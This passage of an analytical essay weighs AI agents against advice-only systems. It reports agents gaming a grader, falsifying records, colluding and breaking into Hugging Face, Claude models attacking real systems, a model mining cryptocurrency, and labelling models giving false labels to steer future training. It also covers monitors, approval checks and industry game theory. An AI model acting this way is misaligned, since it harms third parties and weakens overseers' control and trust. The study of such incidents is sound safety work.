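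Over-persistence can't explain this, because Gemini worked against its task. Its behavior is better evidence of a model acting on an aim that conflicts with its instructions. It is less clear how much this applies to real deployments, because Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for failures and adjusted the scenario as they went, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. In another scenario, a dishonest company founder asked the agent to tidy up his records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with evidence in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek's fault was obeying a bad request, and an adviser could do the same if the founder asked it to draft the false records.

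### Misbehaviour from a model that only answers

Lynch and colleagues also tested models that had no tools and could return only a label. Each model read records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The model then had to label whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt stated that developers would use records with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

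Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records and the correct answer were the same each time, so the models were choosing labels partly for their consequences.

With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. When the researchers restored the looser definition but let models formally decline, the Claude models usually did, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label in 26.7% of attempts. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, possibly because the records involved issues that Claude models treat as especially important.

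In this small-scale case, advisers steered events through their answers. The same models might behave well in most advisory work, and they could steer only because the prompt told them what would happen to the label. Still, the result counts against the idea that restricting a system to answers is enough to stop it from acting on preferences about the world. An AI monitor that watches agents for signs of danger often works under the same conditions, giving a label while knowing what will happen to it.

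### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI published its own account the same day as their report.

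OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

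On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages in a storage system it shared with other agents, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to generate the secret code for any task without breaking into the practice program. But some had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the grader. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others tried to swap the practice programs for easier ones or to falsify the records of their own actions.

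Some agents thought that files stored on Hugging Face might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details that people had left exposed online, and the next day the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part in the attack. It was pointless because OpenAI's grader checked only the code, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

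Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the grader or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 showed an interest in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

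Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was "impossible, peers doing it" and continued. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system because this would be manipulative. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six seem to have considered alerting a person, and none did.

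The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue goals their developers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted the agents to try the tasks honestly, but they spent days trying to deceive a grader. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. This fits the result from Qi and colleagues, whose model learned to attack outside systems after being rewarded for simpler cheating.

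The evidence for instrumental goals is more mixed. The agents gathered login details, internet access and control of computers because these might be useful later, roughly as the theory predicts. But they showed little interest in preserving themselves. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, or to end their run, so that others could learn from the result. A coordinator told one agent to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent went ahead.

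The trouble began because agents with impossible tasks kept trying instead of giving up, but that persistence doesn't explain why agents sacrificed their own chances to help others. OpenAI suspects that training some agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate where they shouldn't, and found that the agents also adopted goals from one another too readily. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but dropped them when another agent posted "GO". A group of agents may do things that few of its members would have done alone.

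People were also slow to notice what the agents were doing. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. A security alert exposed the agents' activity only on 19 July, 11 days after the main message board appeared. By then the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

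The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In later tests, the company found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it hadn't switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates after the incident, when it knew what to look for. If they are right, the incident is stronger evidence of the danger of capable agents without safeguards than of the risk that remains when agents have good ones.

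The independent investigation relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of the model's mistakes and expect that others remain. They also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour.

Nobody gave the same impossible tasks to a model that could only advise. Such a model might have made up a solution or suggested a way to cheat, but people would have had to carry out the attack. It seems very unlikely that 700 people would have joined within a few days because a colleague had posted stolen passwords.

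### Claude on the real internet

Claude models also attacked real systems in four incidents during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran it from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. It wrote more often that it might cause harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

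Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, mistakenly assuming that the company was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to continue when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its targets were real, but usually kept going when researchers reran it.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The behavior it describes is close to simple over-persistence. Even so, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Getting cryptocurrency was an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, but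 it served a single task, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to gather resources for later use.

The cause is less clear than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during the reinforcement learning Anthropic examined. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

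### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out tasks on a computer. During reinforcement learning, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers traced it to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though its instructions had mentioned neither.

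People worried about instrumental goals often cite this case as an example of an agent gathering resources, but the mining may have been exploration. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many different actions, some of them strange. Mining does little to help a model finish an ordinary computer task, and there is no public evidence that the agent planned to spend the proceeds. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether mining became more common as training went on and whether it led to higher rewards.

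The case gives clearer evidence about control. The agent started mining, which its developers hadn't asked for, on equipment they hadn't meant it to use that way, and they learned of it from a firewall. A system that only advises could have recommended mining but couldn't have started it.

### How common is it?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the findings, reports 44 incidents in which agents cheated or overstepped their instructions. METR also judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to run without permission. The incident count helps establish that the problem isn't confined to one developer, but working out how often agents misbehave would also require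 the number of tasks they completed without trouble.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for incidents outside the companies. They collected 183,420 conversations and records that people had posted on the social network X, and used a scoring system to pick out incidents with clear evidence of scheming (which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. They found 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents got around rules against deleting files and destroyed people's work.

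The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If incidents had risen only because people discussed scheming more, the two figures should have been similar. The difference, a factor of about 2.9, could mean that models behaved worse, or that people used agents much more or gave them harder tasks and wider permissions. Without usage figures, the study's data can't separate these explanations. The study also included ordinary chatbots, so its total isn't a count of agent incidents alone.

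OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, cites more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The figure comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the publicity may have led more people to report problems.

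Anthropic is unusual in saying how many records it searched, and the rate of incidents depends heavily on which records are counted. Its widest search covered about 481 million records and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. That is one run in about 69 million, but in most of those records the model had no chance to attack anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 records in which the company thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate must have been higher still among runs that were actually connected to the internet and had no permitted solution, but nobody has published that rate.

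Comparing agents with advisers would require the same kind of measure for both. People use chatbots for billions of short exchanges and agents for fewer, longer jobs, so a rate of harm per conversation would make chatbots look safer even if both caused equal harm for the same amount of useful work. Bad advice is also harder to count than break-ins, which leave records on servers, because a person who follows a subtly wrong recommendation may never trace the damage back to the adviser.

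## Do agents get more done than advisers?

The extra risk from agents might be worth taking if they did much more useful work than advisers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents are worth more because no person slows them down, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute, observe and learn from. If only the first claim is true, limiting AI to advice makes work slower and more expensive. If the second is true as well, advisers will also give worse answers than agents would.

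### What it costs to wait for a person

Suppose an agent completes a task in 1,000 steps of five seconds each, which takes 83 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the approvals add more than eight hours and the task takes seven times as long. Approving only the 20 riskiest steps would add ten minutes. An adviser's user would also have to carry out each step, which usually takes longer than approving it.

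Faster models widen the difference. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the task takes about 8 minutes without approvals, but still takes 508 minutes with an approval at every step. Even 20 approvals would more than double the 8 minutes. Branwen's own example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and a rival with no such person could trade faster.

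Branwen adds that most people want results, and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver asks for directions in order to arrive somewhere. This is true of many errands, but it doesn't follow that people would pay any price to avoid the last step themselves. (Eric Drexler, whom Branwen cites, expects narrow tools to win economically anyway.)

### Do people improve the result?

The delay could be worthwhile if people's involvement improved the work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

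Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so a typical person with AI did better than roughly 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

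Whether a person and an AI do better together than alone depends largely on which of them is better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the earlier data, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. Branwen describes both stages in chess, where human players improved on a program by choosing among its suggested moves until around 2007, when human mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

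These averages support Branwen's view that a person can become a burden, but they are weaker evidence about agents. In a decision task, the AI working alone only has to give an answer, so the loss comes from people overruling good advice or using it badly. A company could avoid that loss by following the adviser more closely, without giving it any power to act. The experiments also measured ordinary performance, whereas a human veto is mainly meant to stop rare disasters.

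The 2026 analysis also has weaknesses. Results varied widely between experiments, few of which tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. The analysis found, more tentatively, that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which is close to how programmers now use coding agents.

### How closely people supervise coding agents

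Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval requests switched off. Anthropic has now made "auto mode" the default for most subscription plans, so an automatic check, rather than the user, decides whether each action may go ahead.

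Anthropic compared human approval with an automatic check in a coding study of 1,053 hired testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But even if the testers had stopped three times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed more than half.

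Someone who approves each of the 1,000 steps by reflex, in two seconds, adds only 33 minutes to the task but gives very little protection. Approving every step carefully takes a working day, and few people could stay careful for that long. Spending ten minutes reviewing the plan may well prevent more harm than quickly approving every step.

Experienced users seem to have learned that agents get more done when they don't have to wait for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1%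 of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions. At that rate, a person would give about a hundred instructions during a task of 1,000 actions.

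In practice, approvals seem to slow work far less than the sevenfold difference in the example would suggest. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic. The difference is probably smaller because real users approve quickly and spend much of their day on other work. Customers were not randomly assigned to auto mode, so some of the 25% may only mean that heavier users adopted it sooner.

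### A year's work in eleven days

Agents' advantage can be much larger on a big project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software. He used Claude agents to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the same work would have taken a small team a year. At Anthropic's public prices, it would have cost about $165,000 with the agents (Willison, 2026).

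Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows and spent most of the time monitoring them. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The new code at first failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. But some agents overwrote one another's files, and some, when told to make everything compile, replaced difficult functions with empty ones.

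The rewrite added more than a million lines, too many for one person to check line by line. Reading one line a second would have taken about seven working weeks. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make a million separate checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. When something went wrong, he corrected the instructions instead of the code.

An adviser could have written the same code, but someone would have had to save each file, run the compiler and paste the errors back, thousands of times. Acting therefore saved a great deal of time, though nobody can say how much of the year it accounts for without a second team using the same model as an adviser. The project was also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.) OpenAI describes a project in which three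 engineers, starting from nothing, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code in five months. That is also impressive, but lines of code are a poor measure of a program's value.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that checking the results of automated work will become the main limit on growth. In its model, which Clark explains in *Import AI 447*, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the result stays high, because verification depends on human attention. If companies skip the checking, measured output keeps rising, but agents increasingly meet their targets without doing what anyone wanted. Clark liked the ideas but suspected that AI had written parts of the paper and that some of the theory was there for show.

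The Bun project fits the argument, because its tests made the work easy to check. If the argument is right, agents have the greatest advantage where a machine can check the work, and a smaller one where a person has to study every result, since an adviser's user would spend that time too.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Branwen thinks the second claim is more important. A system that can choose its own data learns faster than one that must take whatever it gets. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and wants to find that temperature to within one degree. If it runs each test at the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times leaves less than one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take a thousand tests or more.

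Branwen finds similar choices at every level of AI. A network can focus on the important parts of its input, spend longer on hard questions, or look for the training examples that would teach it most. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had reached.

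An agent can always choose only to answer, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This argument holds for ideal systems, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, and a real agent has to learn when acting helps.

Most of Branwen's examples don't require power over the outside world. A chat model that thinks for longer about a hard question is still an adviser. An adviser can also choose the next temperature to test and let a technician run the test, and ten tests will still be enough. AlphaGo is a stronger example because its developers trained it on outcomes, rewarding it for winning. The second claim is therefore a bigger problem for LawZero, which rules out such training, than for a company that trains a model on outcomes and sells only its answers.

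### Learning causes from records

Some critics of Scientist AI make the more fundamental objection that a system which never acts can't do science, because it can learn which things occur together but not what causes them.

Suppose a hospital's records show that 70% of the patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may have given it mostly to mildly ill patients. Suppose 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover with or without the drug. If mild cases make up three-quarters of the patients who took it and one-quarter of those who didn't, the recovery rates will still be 70% and 50%.

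The two explanations predict different results if doctors change who gets the drug. Researchers in causal inference, the field that studies this problem, write P(recovery | drug) for the recovery rate among people who took it, and P(recovery | do(drug)) for the rate if doctors gave it to everybody. If half of all patients are mild cases, the second explanation implies that P(recovery | do(drug)) is 60%, the same as if nobody took the drug. No number of further records can show which explanation is right as long as they leave out how ill people were, but a trial that gives patients the drug at random would.

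So someone has to intervene, but not necessarily the AI. The scientific literature describes an enormous number of experiments, and a system that reads the result of a randomised trial learns the same thing as the doctors who ran it. Reading published results doesn't help with questions that nobody has tested.

An adviser can fill some of the gaps with assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are often right when they write that one thing caused another. If the hospital also recorded how ill each patient was, an adviser could compare equally ill patients and find that the drug made no difference. But it would have to assume that no unrecorded factor also differed between the two groups, which may be wrong.

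An adviser can also propose the experiment that would best separate the remaining explanations, and people can run it and add the result to its data. Waiting for people slows the work more when experiments are short. A day's wait for approval adds about 1% to a three-month drug trial, but a 30-second wait makes a five-second software experiment take seven times as long. An advice-only system should fall behind an agent much faster in computing than in medicine.

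### General agents must contain a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. This result seems at first to support Branwen.

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot that succeeds in 70% of its attempts to open a stiff door. Someone tells it to make 100 attempts, and to choose in advance between two goals: at most k successes, or more than k. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. As the questioner raises k, the robot switches from the second goal to the first at about 70, and this reveals the success rate without anyone looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues use questions like this to recover the probability P of each possible result of each action. Their estimate is wrong by no more than

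√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points for n = 101 and within 2.4 points for n = 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models.

The original proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the state completely, and that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes the last two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The one exception is that an agent doesn't need a world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

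The theorem shows that a general agent must have a good model of the world. Branwen's second claim requires the reverse, that only an agent can get an equally good model. The theorem doesn't settle whether this is true, and one detail of the experiments by Richens and colleagues counts against it. They trained their test agents on records of random actions in a small simulated environment, so the agents learned what each action does without choosing any of the actions in their data. Real records are rarely as useful for this, because people seldom act at random.

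The theorem also gives some indirect support to the case for advisers, because it implies that learning to act well across many tasks is at least as hard as learning to predict what actions will do. An agent can still act well without complete knowledge of causes. If two things always change together, for example, it can reach all its goals without knowing which one causes the other. The result is less reassuring for safety, because an accurate model is most of what a planner needs to find good actions for any well-defined goal.

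### When the answer is a proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Branwen acknowledges Bostrom's point that people could check some of an oracle's answers with little effort.

Mathematical proofs are the most valuable example. Proof-checking programs such as Lean test every logical step, so they can confirm proofs that are far too long for anyone to follow. People still have to check carefully that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to check the proof itself. The proof is just as valuable if the system that found it can't do anything else, so Branwen's first claim hardly applies.

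The second claim may still apply, because developers have used agent-like methods to build systems that find proofs. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by reinforcement learning, using the proof checker Lean to confirm which of its attempts were valid. This is outcome-based training, although the only outcome that counted was whether a proof passed the check. A system like this can be an adviser to mathematicians even if its ability comes from a kind of training that LawZero would forbid. It is unclear whether a system trained only on fixed records could do as well.

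### Where the difference is large

Agents' advantage over advisers looks largest on long computer tasks, such as rewriting software or breaking into networks, where each step takes seconds and a machine can check the result. It can also be large for a single urgent decision. When a power line is about to fail, an agent can respond before an engineer has finished reading an adviser's plan.

Agents' advantage over advisers looks small when a task ends in one answer that people can check, or when the rest of the work is slow. The same power company might take ten years to build new lines, and a week of meetings to discuss an adviser's plan would barely delay them.

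No one has measured the difference for most work in between, such as running a business or a long research project. None of these studies gave equally skilled people the same current model as both an adviser and an agent for the same long task. It is even less certain how much ability a model would lose if developers didn't train it on results, because LawZero hasn't yet built a Predictor on the scale of the leading models, and today's studies compare different ways of using models that already had that training.

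## Would developers hold back from agents if rivals did not?

Competition gives companies a reason to build agents beyond agents' advantage on long computer tasks. A developer that believes agents could cause a catastrophe may build them anyway because it expects others to. If it alone holds back, it loses customers and influence, and its rivals still build agents. This would be true even if agents were only slightly more useful than advisers, as long as customers switched to companies that sold agents.

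### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms each choose whether to build advisers or agents. The first number in each cell of the table is firm A's payoff, and the second is firm B's.

| | B builds advisers | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds advisers** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A builds agents** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B builds advisers, A gets 5 from agents and 3 from advisers. If B builds agents, A gets 2 from agents and 1 from advisers. A therefore does better with agents whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms build agents and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both built advisers. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

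The result can change if a firm that runs agents has to pay an amount d in liability for damage, insurance premiums or legal penalties. A firm with agents then earns 5 − d against a rival with advisers and 2 − d against a rival with agents. Whatever the rival does, advisers are the best choice if d is above 2, and agents are still the best choice if d is below 1.

When d is between 1 and 2, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. For example, when d is 1.5, a firm whose rival builds advisers earns 3.5 from agents and 3 from advisers, but if the rival builds agents, it earns 0.5 from agents and 1 from advisers. One firm therefore builds agents and the other builds advisers. This outcome is still dangerous if a single misaligned superintelligent agent is enough to cause a catastrophe.

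Fear of catastrophe affects the game differently from d, because a catastrophe would hurt both firms, whichever one built the agent. Suppose each firm has an expected loss of 3 from this danger, whether one firm or both build agents. A firm whose rival builds advisers now gets 3 from advisers and 2 from agents, so it holds back. If the rival builds agents, the firm gets −2 from advisers and −1 from agents, so it builds agents too. Two firms that take the danger seriously could therefore both hold back or both build agents, depending on what each expects the other to do.

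A frightened firm would hold back alone only if its own agents added enough to the danger (more than 1 in this example). Developers who say that someone else would build agents anyway assume that theirs add less than that.

### What the companies have done

The sums at stake are very large. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which would be hard to pay for if it gave up its most profitable products. The revenue includes chatbots, so it doesn't show how much agents earn. But it does show how large d would have to be, since a fine of $100 million would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

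In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The next day it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). So a company will sometimes hold back a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but delaying one model costs far less than leaving the market for agents.

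Anthropic has become less willing to pause alone but more willing to pause with others. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics raised this decision again in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. A firm that feared a catastrophe but expected its rivals to continue would behave this way, but so might a firm that only wanted to look responsible without giving anything up.

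In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the statement didn't mention agents or advisers. It is still relevant to the choice between them because the signatories were worried about AI systems that take over the work of building their successors, and only agents could do that without people.

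The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a count that found about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, pointed out that a joint slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing not to sell something, which gives them another reason to want a government involved.

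Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that some investors dismissed the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to write rules that would protect them from competitors. The signatures can't show whether those investors are right, because in both versions of the game each firm would sign an agreement, preferring a world where everyone builds advisers to one where everyone builds agents. In the original version, each would then break it. An agreement between such firms would need inspectors and penalties, and checking would be difficult because an adviser is so easy to turn into an agent.

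### What governments have done

A government that wants AI for military use can punish a company for holding back. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, though nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist.

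This is close to the table's bottom-left cell, where one firm refuses and its rival takes the business. The designation also has the opposite effect to d, the penalty on agents, because it penalizes refusing to build them. If refusing lowers a firm's payoff by 1, d has to exceed 3 instead of 2 before advisers become the best choice whatever the rival does.

The US government has mostly left safety to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties, so it adds little to d. It also doesn't limit what AI systems may do on their own.

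The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate much, because America was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" A player in the game who expects to get the 5 would reason the same way.

Who should act first is also unsettled within the United States. In July, the companies' employees asked the federal government to develop ways of slowing down. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate among themselves.

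France gathered a wider group in November for the Paris Call. The Dutch government's text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate", and all the signatories agreed to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

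Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no common limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. Those absences would matter more if the text restricted agents. A signatory allowed to sell only advisers would then get the payoff of 1 when competing with a rival free to sell agents.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

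The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people must keep control of life-and-death decisions and that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His position comes close to an advice-only rule for decisions to kill, since an AI system could still recommend a target. Such a rule covers the activity in which states have the strongest reasons to break it and are least willing to let others inspect them.

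Earlier proposals went further. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause after such a finding. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a call for a moratorium on superintelligence that more than 50,000 people endorsed in 2025. Both proposals would limit sufficiently capable advisers as well as dangerous agents, so developers would give up more than under a rule that applied only to agents.

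### Would a safe alternative make an agreement easier?

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the competitive argument. They write that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that global coordination is the only solution. But they hope coordination will be easier if people can get most of the benefits of AI safely.

Suppose that, in the game, better advisers add 1 to the payoff of any firm that builds them. Two firms with advisers then get 4 each, and a firm with advisers gets 2 if its rival has agents. A firm with agents still gets 5 − d against a rival with advisers and 2 − d against a rival with agents. Advisers are now the best choice whenever d is above 1, rather than above 2. Every improvement in advisers reduces the penalty that governments would have to impose, and a smaller penalty should be easier to agree on.

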